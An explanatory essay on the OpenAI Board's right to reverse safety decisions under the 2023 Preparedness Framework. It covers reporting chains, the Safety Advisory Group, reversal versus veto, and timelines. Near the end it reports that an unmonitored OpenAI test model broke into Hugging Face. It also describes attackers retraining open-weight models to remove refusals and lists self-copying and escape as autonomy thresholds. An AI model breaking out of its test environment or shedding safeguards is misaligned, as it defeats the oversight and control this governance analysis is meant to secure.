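# The OpenAI board's right to reverse safety decisions under the Preparedness Framework

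## OpenAI's board, its leadership and the 2023 safety framework

The Preparedness Framework is the set of rules that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to develop further or release. OpenAI published the first version (the 2023 framework) on 18 December 2023 and a second version (the 2025 framework) in April 2025. Under the 2023 framework, the chief executive made these decisions on the advice of an internal group, and OpenAI's board of directors could reverse them.

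The board headed a nonprofit, founded in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars that OpenAI expected to spend on computing and staff. OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn from the company and gave the nonprofit's board control of it (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. A decision to hold back a finished model seems to involve such a conflict, although OpenAI's example was payouts to investors and employees.

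The arrangement was still in place in November 2023, when OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. "The Board", capitalized, means the nonprofit's board of directors. The for-profit company now has a separate board.

On 17 November 2023 the Board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back under a new Board. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Bret Taylor told staff that its three members were Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on. The new Board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the episode. According to the summary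 that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

The directors who received the framework were very new as a group. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported the formal reinstatement and the three-member Board on 29 November, less than three weeks before OpenAI published the framework. Altman was not on the Board that December. He rejoined in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, and became one of seven members of the Board that could reverse his decisions.

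### What the framework was for

OpenAI wanted to decide in advance how to recognise a dangerous model and what to do next. The introduction to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls for "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". OpenAI used "proactive" to mean that it would develop the science before it was first needed. The rules applied before release and also during training, when staff were to test intermediate versions of a model.

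The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many individuals. OpenAI did not specify how many. The definition includes existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. Other programmes at the company handled bias, false answers and more ordinary misuse.

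Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team behind the document. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*, he said that the guidelines largely formalised processes OpenAI had already followed, and that his team had worked out the details over the previous couple of months. That suggests the work began around October, before Altman's dismissal, but OpenAI could have added the clause on the Board before or after the crisis. According to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, Madry resigned when the Board dismissed Altman and returned when Altman did. He also said in that article that he believed the Board took the risks of AI seriously.

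### Categories and levels of risk

OpenAI chose four categories of risk to track. Cybersecurity concerns the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems. CBRN covers help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Persuasion concerns content that changes what people believe or do. Model autonomy is the ability of a model to act, acquire resources or improve itself without a person directing each step. Under the framework, OpenAI would also keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that might require a new category.

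The framework rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. Low meant that the category was not yet a significant problem. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium or lower, could develop but not release one rated High, and had to stop developing one rated Critical.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers markedly more productive at key tasks, for example twice as fast | Finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | Develops working attacks on previously unknown flaws across all software, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
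| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, gives anyone meaningful help in creating a known one, or completes the laboratory work without human intervention |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to bring about change across a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
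| Model autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended research work on OpenAI's own kind of code that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself with minimal instruction, escapes from existing security, or does AI research fully on its own |

A rise in one category was enough to trigger the procedures. OpenAI reasoned that abilities do not grow at the same rate in every field, so a rule that required all four to rise together would take effect too late. It called the thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. Much of the wording is also open to interpretation. Two careful testers could look at the same results and disagree on whether a model gives a biologist "meaningfully improved assistance", and under these rules that disagreement could determine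 whether the model went on sale.

### Risk before and after mitigation

Each model was to have two scores in every category. The score before mitigation was to reflect the worst behavior testers could elicit from the model without safeguards. They were to test the base model with purpose-written prompts, as well as versions they had trained further for a particular misuse. OpenAI committed to repeating the tests as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever a model's effective computing power had more than doubled.

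The score after mitigation comes from the same tests, run on the model with its safeguards, or mitigations, in place. These might include training the model to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a scorecard for an imaginary model. The model could buy extra server space when testers gave it enough supporting software, but it failed with mitigations in place, and its autonomy score fell from Medium to Low.

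Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model, meaning release it in any form for use outside the company, only if its score after mitigation was Medium or below. It could develop a model further only if that score was High or below.

Suppose a model reaches High for biological threats before mitigation. If safeguards bring it down to Medium, OpenAI may release it. If it stays at High, OpenAI may continue training it but must keep it inside the company. If a model is at Critical even with its safeguards, OpenAI must stop making it more capable but may keep working to make it safer. OpenAI must also have hardened its security by the time any model reaches High before mitigation, so that nobody can steal the model and remove its safeguards.

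Applying the rules requires judgement. OpenAI counted restricting a release to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so the same model might be too dangerous for the public but acceptable for a vetted group of customers. For a model heading towards Critical, the company would continue to increase its capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. Someone has to judge whether the evidence supports a given risk level and whether the safeguards are good enough to lower it, and the Board could reverse those judgements.

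The framework divides the work among four parties. The Preparedness team, which Madry led, tests models, forecasts risks and reports its findings. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body whose members OpenAI Leadership appoints in consultation with the Board, assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI Leadership, which is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The Board, the only one of the four with authority over the chief executive, oversees how Leadership applies the framework and may reverse a decision or require a different course.

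### "Veto power" in the press

In December 2023, much of the press presented the plan as giving the Board more power. Bloomberg reported that the directors could hold back a model even if the company's leadership had judged it safe, and took this as a further sign that OpenAI was "empowering its directors". Other outlets soon called this power a veto. Business Insider ran the headline *OpenAI is giving its board veto powers over Sam Altman* (2023), and Thorbecke, in *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, wrote of the Board "vetoing the deployment" of a risky model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* went furthest and said the Board had the final say over the release of artificial general intelligence, a system smarter than humans. It added that the new directors were much friendlier to Altman than the old ones.

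Some of this was close to OpenAI's own language. The framework describes Leadership as the final decision-maker, "with the option for the OpenAI Board of Directors to overrule", so Bloomberg had good grounds for its headline. Other accounts were less precise. Business Insider reported that the Board, not Altman, would have final authority, then quoted an OpenAI statement in which Leadership is the decision-maker and the Board "holds the right to reverse decisions". The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) wrongly gives that power to the Preparedness team, which can test and report but cannot block anything, though the article correctly names the Board. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) gave the most exact summary, in which executives make the decisions and the Board can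 reverse them.

How much power the Board gained is also uncertain. It already governed the company, and a month earlier it had removed Altman as chief executive. He had told a Bloomberg interviewer in June 2023 that the Board could fire him and that he thought this was important. A board that can dismiss a chief executive can presumably overrule him on a single model, even without a written right to do so. But dismissal is drastic, and the November attempt had collapsed within days. The written right to reverse a single decision gave the directors a less drastic option, and the framework also promised that they would receive the relevant documents without having to ask.

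The term "veto" needs the most scrutiny, because a veto ordinarily stops a measure before it takes effect, while a power to reverse applies to a decision already made. The framework does not require the Board to approve a release in advance. If Leadership approved a model and the company released it the same afternoon, the Board could still order its withdrawal, but outsiders would already have had access to it. Whether the Board could in effect veto a decision would depend on how early it learned of it and how quickly it could respond.

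The first question is how OpenAI meant the reversal right to work. The others are what the 2025 framework changed and whether the Board has ever used the right.

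## How a safety finding reached the board under the 2023 rules

The Board could reverse only decisions it knew about, and the 2023 framework gave it no technical staff of its own. Directors would learn about a dangerous model almost entirely from people who worked for the chief executive. In the framework's Operations pages, OpenAI set out who was to write each document leading to a decision and who was to receive it.

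### The monthly report

The Preparedness team was to test models, forecast risk, keep a scorecard of risk levels, and gather evidence of how people were misusing deployed models. Every month it was to send the SAG, Leadership and the Board a report on all this work, including any protective steps it recommended.

Directors would normally first learn of a finding from this monthly report. It was also the only document OpenAI promised them directly from the people who ran the tests, so they could later compare it with whatever the Safety Advisory Group passed on. OpenAI dropped the report from the 2025 framework.

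OpenAI described the route differently elsewhere. The framework's introduction mentions regular reports only to the SAG. In its announcement, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said the SAG would review all reports and send them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Madry told Bloomberg that his team would report to the SAG, which would then send recommendations to Altman and the Board. In the announcement and Madry's account, the SAG handles the findings before any director does. The Operations pages are probably the best guide to what OpenAI intended, because they are the most detailed. The difference still matters, because a Board that received only the SAG's version would have trouble telling what the SAG had left out.

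The SAG chair, Leadership or the Board could also change how often the report came out. There are good reasons for this, since a month between reports might be too long during a large training run and too short when nothing was happening. But the wording let Leadership space the reports further apart without the Board's agreement, and the directors could change the schedule back only if they noticed.

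A report was also limited by the tests behind it. Zvi doubted that any small team, however skilled, could find everything that users across the internet would find after a release. If the testers missed a dangerous ability, nobody above them was likely to discover it from their report.

It is hard to say when the reports began, and OpenAI did not commit to publishing them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI claimed to be adopting the framework at once, although its tests were only illustrative and the company had not yet launched the scorecard. In its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI said that the Board and its new safety committee would "continue to receive regular reports" on current and future models. This suggests that some regular reporting existed by then, although OpenAI did not say that it was monthly.

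### Review by the Safety Advisory Group

A finding that called for action went to the SAG as a case, a proposal with the evidence for it. For example, the Preparedness team might propose raising a model's score. Any team could also propose a change to the framework itself, but it had to supply the new wording and the evidence for and against the change.

The SAG was to assess the merits of each case. Its chair would then forward the case to Leadership, with possible next steps in draft and the reasons for them, and share it with the Board and the Preparedness team. The next steps might include approving a new score, or speeding up security work because the company expected a higher level of risk. The directors would thus have much the same file as the chief executive before Leadership decided.

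Leadership was to consult the Board before appointing the SAG's members and chair, but the Board could not choose or refuse a member. Membership was to rotate every year to bring in fresh views, though Leadership could reappoint people to keep some experience in the group. A chief executive could therefore get rid of a troublesome member by waiting for the year to end.

All of this took place inside the company. OpenAI drew the group from different departments, and Zvi thought it should also have had some outside members. The group existed by February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) mentioned it in an update on its voluntary commitments. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that even the revised framework did not identify the group's members.

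The SAG's chair made any final decision the group needed to make. If the members split, the chair's view would become the recommendation, and OpenAI did not require the chair to tell anyone about the split. A director reading the file could easily mistake one person's judgement for a consensus. The Preparedness team's own report would help the director spot a disagreement only if it was between that team and the SAG.

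OpenAI also told the SAG to recommend the least disruptive measures that would not compromise safety, and to treat a pause in development or deployment as a last resort. This is reasonable advice, since an internal committee that kept proposing to stop work could quickly lose influence. But directors would probably seldom see a recommendation to stop, because the SAG would normally recommend adding safeguards and continuing, even in some cases where the evidence was worrying.

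The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could only make recommendations, and Leadership did not need to hear from it before deciding. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the SAG's position to that of the engineers before the space shuttle Challenger launch, who could advise against launching but had no veto, while the people who decided were under political pressure. He would have required the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the Board all to agree before a potentially risky release.

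### Leadership's decision

Leadership made the final decisions and was also responsible for seeing that staff carried out the mitigations. It could also decide the risk level, because the SAG chair would send it changes to the scorecard for approval. If the Preparedness team rated a model High for biological threats and the chief executive thought the evidence too weak, the chief executive could apparently keep the score at Medium, and the restrictions that come with High would not apply. The Board could weigh that decision against the team's report and the SAG's case, if it read them in time.

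Leadership could also decide without the SAG. OpenAI added this rule "for the avoidance of doubt", so that the SAG could not "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out its review. The rule makes sense in an emergency, because the chief executive should not have to wait for a committee before withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous. But OpenAI did not limit the rule to emergencies or to decisions that made things safer, so it applied equally to a decision to release a model.

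The largest gap in the chain probably arose if Leadership skipped the SAG, because the SAG chair had the duty to share a case with the Board and might then have no case to share. Directors would still have the monthly report. OpenAI also made a general promise to document its decisions and make them visible to the Board, but it set no deadline and gave nobody in particular the job of telling the directors.

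OpenAI may not have expected the Board to use its power to reverse decisions for ordinary releases. In a later safety update, OpenAI wrote that the SAG reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations "ahead of deployment". It also wrote that the Board oversees Leadership's decisions, but did not say whether this happens before or after a release.

### The fast track

If a severe risk developed too quickly for the monthly reporting cycle, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to process its report urgently. The SAG chair was also to coordinate with Leadership on any immediate response.

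OpenAI did not mention the Board in this part of the rules. The ordinary duty to share the case presumably still applied, since OpenAI did not suspend it, but the chair could comply after Leadership had acted. The delay would hardly matter if Leadership halted training, which directors worried about safety are unlikely to want to undo, but it would matter much more if Leadership considered the warning and decided to carry on.

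To prepare for such events, OpenAI planned for the SAG to call for safety drills at least once a year. Staff would practise their response and test whether it held up under the pressures of the company's business and culture. OpenAI did not say whether directors would take part, though a drill would have been an easy way to find out how long it took to reach them.

### What the Board could find out

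*OpenAI Preparedness Framework* welcomed these arrangements and called it rare for a leading AI company to promise its board specific information, or any specific power other than removing the chief executive. It also noted that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had promised to share test results with its board and to have the board approve changes to its safety policy. At OpenAI, changes to the framework were handled like any other case, so Leadership could approve them and the Board could only overrule that approval afterwards.

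OpenAI promised to send the Board documents without being asked, which helps with oversight because directors cannot ask about a test they have never heard of. But OpenAI promised only "appropriate documentation" and did not say who would judge what was appropriate. The people best placed to judge were those the Board was supposed to oversee.

Directors could also require reports and information from Leadership, presumably including the raw results of a test or the SAG's reasons for rejecting a proposal. However, the answers would come from Leadership, whose decision the Board might be questioning. OpenAI did not give the Board a separate right to question the testers, although nothing in the framework prevented a director from contacting a tester.

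An audit could have given the Board a view from outside the company. Independent auditors were to check the scorecard tests and the mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The SAG would set a schedule for these audits, and Leadership or the Board could request one. But OpenAI also wrote that decisions about audits would follow the standard process, in which the SAG chair makes a recommendation, Leadership decides, and the Board can overrule. It is unclear whether the Board would get an audit whenever it asked, or whether the chief executive could refuse and the Board would have to overrule him to have the tests checked.

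Redactions could have made all these documents less useful. OpenAI said that reports and decisions would be visible to the Board and within the company, "with redactions as needed given internal compartmentalization of research work". It may have had only employees in mind, but the sentence also covers the Board, and OpenAI did not say who would decide on the redactions. For a model that reached High before mitigation, OpenAI's suggested security measures included restricting information about it to a short list of named people. Unless directors were on that list, they might have learned less about a model as it became more dangerous.

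### Why directors needed the papers early

A director who receives a case at the same time as the chief executive can still influence the decision by questioning the evidence, asking for an audit, or warning that the Board will reverse a release. A week after the release, none of this would keep the model from the public. The Board also needed its own copy of the papers so that it did not have to rely on the chief executive's summary.

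Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, a member of the Board that dismissed Altman, accused him of giving directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". She also said that the Board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a more specific account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In that account, Altman told the Board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, the company's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. According to the same account, Altman did not tell the Board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

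These accounts draw on people who were in conflict with Altman, and Taylor, the new chair, objected to Toner's account. In a statement quoted by Gupta, he said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues and pointed out that the WilmerHale review had not found that safety concerns were behind the dismissal. His reply concerns the reasons for the dismissal and leaves open whether the information about safety processes was accurate.

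Under the 2023 rules, if a chief executive claimed that the SAG had recommended three changes, a director could check the claim against the file from the SAG chair. The rules might not have alerted the Board to the launch of ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not require anyone to tell the Board the date of a release. They also might not have covered the test in India. The *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* post warned that it was unclear how the framework applied to models that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, which might be able to deploy them itself.

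Directors also had to understand what they received. Gizmodo noted that the earlier Board had consisted largely of researchers and advocates of AI safety, while the new members came from politics and business. To oversee a biological risk assessment, a director who is not a biologist needs someone to explain what the results mean and which tests are missing. Under the framework, the natural people to ask were the Preparedness team and the SAG.

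### OpenAI's two examples

The framework ends with two imaginary cases. In one, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model has reached High risk for persuasion before mitigation. The team records the new score and the evidence in its monthly report. The SAG chair accepts the finding, so the company must not release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium. The company must also protect the model from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

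The Preparedness team consults other departments and plans safeguards. The SAG agrees with the plan, and its chair sends the matter to Leadership for a final decision. Leadership and the Board receive all the documents. Leadership accepts the High score and the plan, and the Board "does not overrule the decision". The team keeps testing the model through the rest of its development and finds that the safeguards keep the risk at Medium. Outside auditors confirm this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", before the release is approved.

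OpenAI did not say who that someone is. In the example, the Board does not reverse Leadership's decision to accept the score and the plan for safeguards, which comes well before the release. The directors may have received several more monthly reports by the time the model is ready, but the example does not mention the Board again. If the safeguards had worked less well than hoped, the Board would have needed to notice this in the later reports.

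In the cybersecurity example, the Preparedness team finds a much more effective way of prompting models and now forecasts that a model still in training will reach Critical within six months. The team asks for the fast track. The SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast, so OpenAI must strengthen its security and stop developing the model until it has safeguards that keep the risk at High or below. The SAG works out a plan with other teams, the chief executive approves it, and the Board again does not overrule the decision. Monthly tests then show that the safeguards are sufficient, and outside auditors confirm the result before OpenAI resumes the development that would take the model to Critical.

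In this example, OpenAI did not mention sending any documents to the Board, although directors must have heard of the plan if they decided not to reverse it. Six months would normally be enough time to inform them, so the example is a mild test of the fast track. A model that was already public and had just shown a dangerous new ability would have been a harder test.

In both examples, the Board's only role is that it does not overrule the plan. This would be true whether the directors had studied the evidence and agreed with the plan or had reviewed nothing. The examples are also easy for the Board because the testers, the SAG and Leadership agree on caution at every stage. OpenAI gave no example in which the team warned of a High risk, the chief executive approved the release anyway, and the directors had to decide what to do.

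## How the board could reverse a decision, and what limited it

In both of OpenAI's hypothetical cases, the Board left the plan alone. Its power to act if it disagreed came from one sentence in the 2023 framework, which states that the Board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" where "necessary".

The Board can reverse a decision, for example by cancelling a release that Leadership has approved. It can also mandate a revised course. Directors could keep a model on sale but restrict it to vetted customers, or order another month of testing. This second power would probably matter more in practice, because few safety decisions are a plain yes or no. It may also let the Board act when Leadership has made no decision to reverse, such as when a chief executive does not act on a warning.

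In its shorter public announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power and Forms in Generative AI Safety Advisory* (2023), OpenAI wrote that the Board "holds the right to reverse decisions". That sounds firmer than the framework's "may" and has no condition attached, but the announcement also left out the power to set a different course. Gizmodo and Thorbecke both quoted the announcement's wording, so their readers would not have seen the words "where necessary". The framework is the better guide to the right because it is the document OpenAI adopted.

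OpenAI called Leadership the "default decision-maker" and wrote that the Board "may review certain decisions taken". The word "taken" is fairly good evidence that OpenAI expected directors to review decisions after Leadership had made them, and "certain" suggests that they would not review all of them. However, OpenAI (2023) wrote in the framework's introduction that the SAG would prepare both the company's leaders and the Board for "the safety decisions they need to make", which suggests that the Board would also make decisions of its own. This is probably loose drafting, because nothing in the Operations pages gives the Board an initial decision to make.

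Directors could cancel a release or order one that the chief executive had refused, although the framework's limits on High and Critical models would presumably still apply. Zvi objected to treating the two kinds of decision alike, because he wanted stopping to be easier than starting. He proposed that the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the Board each have a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency until people had time to think.

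### Reversal, veto and prior approval

OpenAI could have involved the Board at a different point. The options are easiest to compare by what happens when the directors do nothing.

| Design | When the Board acts | If the Board does nothing | What the design requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Any time after Leadership decides, including after launch | The decision stands, and takes effect as soon as Leadership wishes | Directors who find out early and respond quickly |
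| Veto | After Leadership decides but before the decision takes effect | The decision takes effect | Notice to the Board and a pause before launch |
| Prior approval | Before the decision can take effect | The model stays inside the company | Directors with the time and knowledge to judge each case |

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's choice of reversal over a veto. Directors are part-time and most are not engineers, so it makes sense to leave ordinary decisions to people who work on the models every day. The company can also shut down a dangerous system without waiting for a board meeting. The right to reverse a decision does not expire, whereas a veto would lapse on the day of the launch. If users discover six months later that a model can do something the testers missed, the Board can still act.

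The Board's power to reverse decisions might affect them even if it were never used, because a chief executive who expects to be overruled may consult the Board first. Zvi made a similar point, that in theory, if one party decides and another can overrule it, the second party is really deciding. He doubted that it would be so simple at OpenAI, and asked how the company would ensure that directors felt able to use the power and deferred to management neither too much nor too little.

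A veto would keep the model inside the company while directors considered it, but it would require a pause between decision and launch. The pause would delay harmless releases as well as dangerous ones, unless OpenAI limited it to models that had reached High before mitigation. With only a veto, directors could also stop a plan but not improve it.

Prior approval protects best against mistakes that nobody can undo. It obliges directors to look at the evidence and makes them answerable for the result. But directors may approve whatever management proposes, particularly if a company releases many models a year, and the chief executive can then say that the Board agreed. OpenAI uses prior approval among its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can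 use it. The directors have a much looser role, in that the Board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may oversee these decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, involved the board earlier. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decisions. If they chose to go ahead with a model, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before proceeding. The policy did not add a specific right for the board to reverse a release. OpenAI's board had a stated right to do so, but no firm promise of notice before launch. Anthropic has since replaced the October 2024 version with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0 of February 2026, so some details of this contrast may no longer hold.

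### What OpenAI left unsaid

The biggest omission is that the framework requires no waiting period between Leadership's decision and a launch. OpenAI also set no deadline for the Board's review. This partly helps the directors, because nobody can tell them they are too late, but it also lets them put off a review indefinitely.

OpenAI did not explain when a reversal would be "necessary". The same passage also let the Board require information "as necessary to fulfill the BoD's oversight role" (BoD means the Board). A director might conclude that a reversal is necessary whenever proper oversight calls for one, while a chief executive might reply that it is necessary only when a catastrophe is likely and every milder measure has failed. The framework's introduction says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but this standard is too general to settle an argument about whether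 a particular safeguard was good enough. In practice the directors would judge for themselves, as nobody at the company has authority over them. Because the wording is vague, however, management could dispute the need for a reversal, and a hesitant director could justify waiting.

The framework has no voting rule. Delaware law, which governs the OpenAI nonprofit, lets a majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum act for the board, unless the certificate of incorporation or the bylaws require more. Under that default, two of the three directors in December 2023 could have reversed a decision. After the board grew to seven in March 2024, a reversal at a full meeting would have needed four votes. Bylaws are the natural place to set notice periods and voting thresholds, so OpenAI's could in principle make a reversal easier or harder. But the framework does not refer to them, and they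 would be a strange place to define when a reversal is necessary or to require a pause before a model launches.

OpenAI also did not require the Board to give reasons for a reversal, so Leadership could apparently receive one without explanation. The SAG chair, by contrast, had to send Leadership a rationale with each case. Employees might have learned of a reversal, because OpenAI said that decisions would be visible within the company, subject to redactions. It made no such promise to the public. There are sound reasons to keep some details private, since explaining why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it, but these reasons hardly apply to disclosing that a reversal took place.

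OpenAI has since accepted duties of this kind for management's decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification might fail. OpenAI must also publish material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. There is no matching rule for a reversal by the Board. OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release.

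The Board also depended on leadership to carry out its reversals. If a chief executive complied slowly, or restricted a model less than the directors had intended, the framework provided no further step, and the directors would again have to rely on the threat of dismissal.

### Did the Board already have this power?

The reversal right arguably added nothing, since a board that can dismiss a chief executive can presumably overrule him too. Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law supports this view by giving a board authority to manage its corporation's business and affairs or direct those who do. The section also applies to nonprofits without shareholders, unless their certificates provide otherwise. In the framework, OpenAI called the Board its "ultimate governing body."

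This seems right as an account of legal power. If the directors' authority comes from the statute and the nonprofit's control of the company, a phrase such as "where necessary" in an internal policy can hardly have reduced it. The Board could still have stopped a release for reasons outside the framework, such as a risk too small to count as catastrophic.

The sentence and the rules around it could still matter. Section 141 gives directors authority but does not provide them with test results. Under the 2023 framework, they were to receive a monthly report and a copy of each SAG case, which was probably the framework's most useful contribution. Delaware's Court of Chancery had already written in the 1996 Caremark case that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. A director who received regular warnings about a model would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

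The framework also made it normal for directors to ask questions. Without it, a director who asked for one model's biological test results might have seemed to be provoking a conflict with management, a sensitive matter so soon after Altman's return.

Finally, OpenAI had told the public how its decisions were supposed to work, so employees and journalists could now ask whether the Board had seen the evidence for a release and why it had let the release go ahead. This gain is weaker than the other two because OpenAI did not have to publish reversals or reviews, which left outsiders with little means of checking whether the company followed its stated process.

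### How many days the Board would have

A hypothetical case with dates makes the lack of a waiting period easier to judge. In the spring of 2024, the Preparedness team finds that a new model has reached High for biological threats before mitigation. Safeguards bring the score down to Medium, though some testers doubt they will hold. The team sends its report on the first of each month.

| Invented date | Event | Days until launch |
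|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The team obtains the test result | 41 |
| 1 April | The monthly report reaches the SAG, Leadership and the Board | 15 |
| 10 April | The SAG chair sends Leadership the case and recommends release, with a copy to the Board | 6 |
| 12 April, a Friday | Leadership approves the release | 4 |
| 16 April, a Tuesday | OpenAI launches the model | 0 |

The directors learn the result 26 days after the testers do. They then have 15 days to ask questions, but for most of that time there is no decision to reverse. Once Leadership decides, the directors have four days, including a weekend, to read the SAG's case, get answers from the people who disagree with it, hold a meeting and vote. This is feasible for directors who have been following the model closely, but leaves little time for anyone who first opens the file on the Friday evening.

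The directors would have less warning if the team obtained its result on 2 April, one day after sending the monthly report, and the other dates stayed the same. They would first hear of the problem from the SAG's case, six days before the launch. If Leadership used its right to decide without the SAG, the directors might receive nothing until the next monthly report on 1 May, when the model would have been public for 15 days.

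A rule that no such model could launch until 14 days after Leadership's decision would have moved the launch from 16 to 26 April and given the Board 14 days instead of four. A ten-day delay matters in a competitive market, but it seems modest for a model that has reached High, and OpenAI could have allowed the directors to waive the wait when they were satisfied.

OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity by a model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Neither framework sets a target for how soon such an alert should reach a director.

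### Models that nobody can call back

The effect of a late reversal depends on how the model was released. Most people use OpenAI's models on servers that OpenAI or its partners control, so if the Board reversed such a release, the company could switch off access. That would prevent further use, but the company could not take back answers that people had already received, which might include instructions for a weapon.

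The Board could not fully reverse a decision to publish a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, copy it, and train it further. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The Board could have ordered the company to take down the files the next day, but anyone who had already downloaded them would still have had them and could have passed them on.

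OpenAI acknowledged this in the model card, the technical document that came with the release. The company warned that attackers might retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Its staff had therefore tried the attack themselves. They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, and the SAG concluded that even this version did not reach High. The test was sensible, and it had to be done before the release, because reversing the decision even a week afterward would have achieved very little.

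The 2025 framework, which was in force by then, has no separate rules for the Board on such releases. Its appendix of possible safeguards lists "releasing weights" as an access condition that OpenAI can vary between users, alongside limits on how many requests a customer may send. OpenAI can tighten a request limit at any time, but it cannot restrict access to weights that are already public. One of the framework's criteria for tracking a dangerous capability is that the harm should be "instantaneous or irremediable", so the framework is aimed at the harms that reversing a decision is least able to repair. The Board would need a veto or prior approval to have reliable protection in the case of published weights.

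Some harm can also occur before any release. Constantin reported that, during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The directors could not have prevented this by reversing a launch, because there had been none. They would have had to change an earlier decision about how to run the test. Their power to "mandate a revised course of action" is broad enough to cover that decision, but they could have used it in time only if someone had told them the test was risky.

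### The difficulty of overruling the chief executive

The same incident shows why directors cannot rely on management alone to warn them of danger. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If the Board had asked management about the danger beforehand, it would probably have received a sincere but wrong answer. Worries about Altman's candour are therefore only part of the problem. To reverse a decision in such a case, directors would need a reason to distrust the company's own experts, who would have produced most of the evidence.

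Once Altman rejoined the Board in March 2024, he could vote on whether to reverse his own decisions. In May, the Board also put him on its new safety committee with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) suggested that his role might attract scrutiny, because Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had just left the company and accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Altman left the committee in September 2024 but stayed on the Board.

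The chief executive's one vote in seven is unlikely to decide the matter. His presence could still affect the discussion, because the other directors would be weighing his judgement in front of him. They could ask him to leave, and a well-run board might do so routinely, but neither framework requires it. OpenAI's older rule against voting with a conflict of interest applied to directors with a financial stake in the company, so it would not cover a chief executive who had no such stake but wanted to defend his own decision.

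When the board fired Altman in November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Gizmodo wrote that the Board had "nearly tanked the company". New directors could reasonably fear that publicly overruling him would lead staff and investors to take his side again. This fear would discourage them most from reversing a decision about a flagship model that the company had already advertised, which is also where a reversal would matter most.

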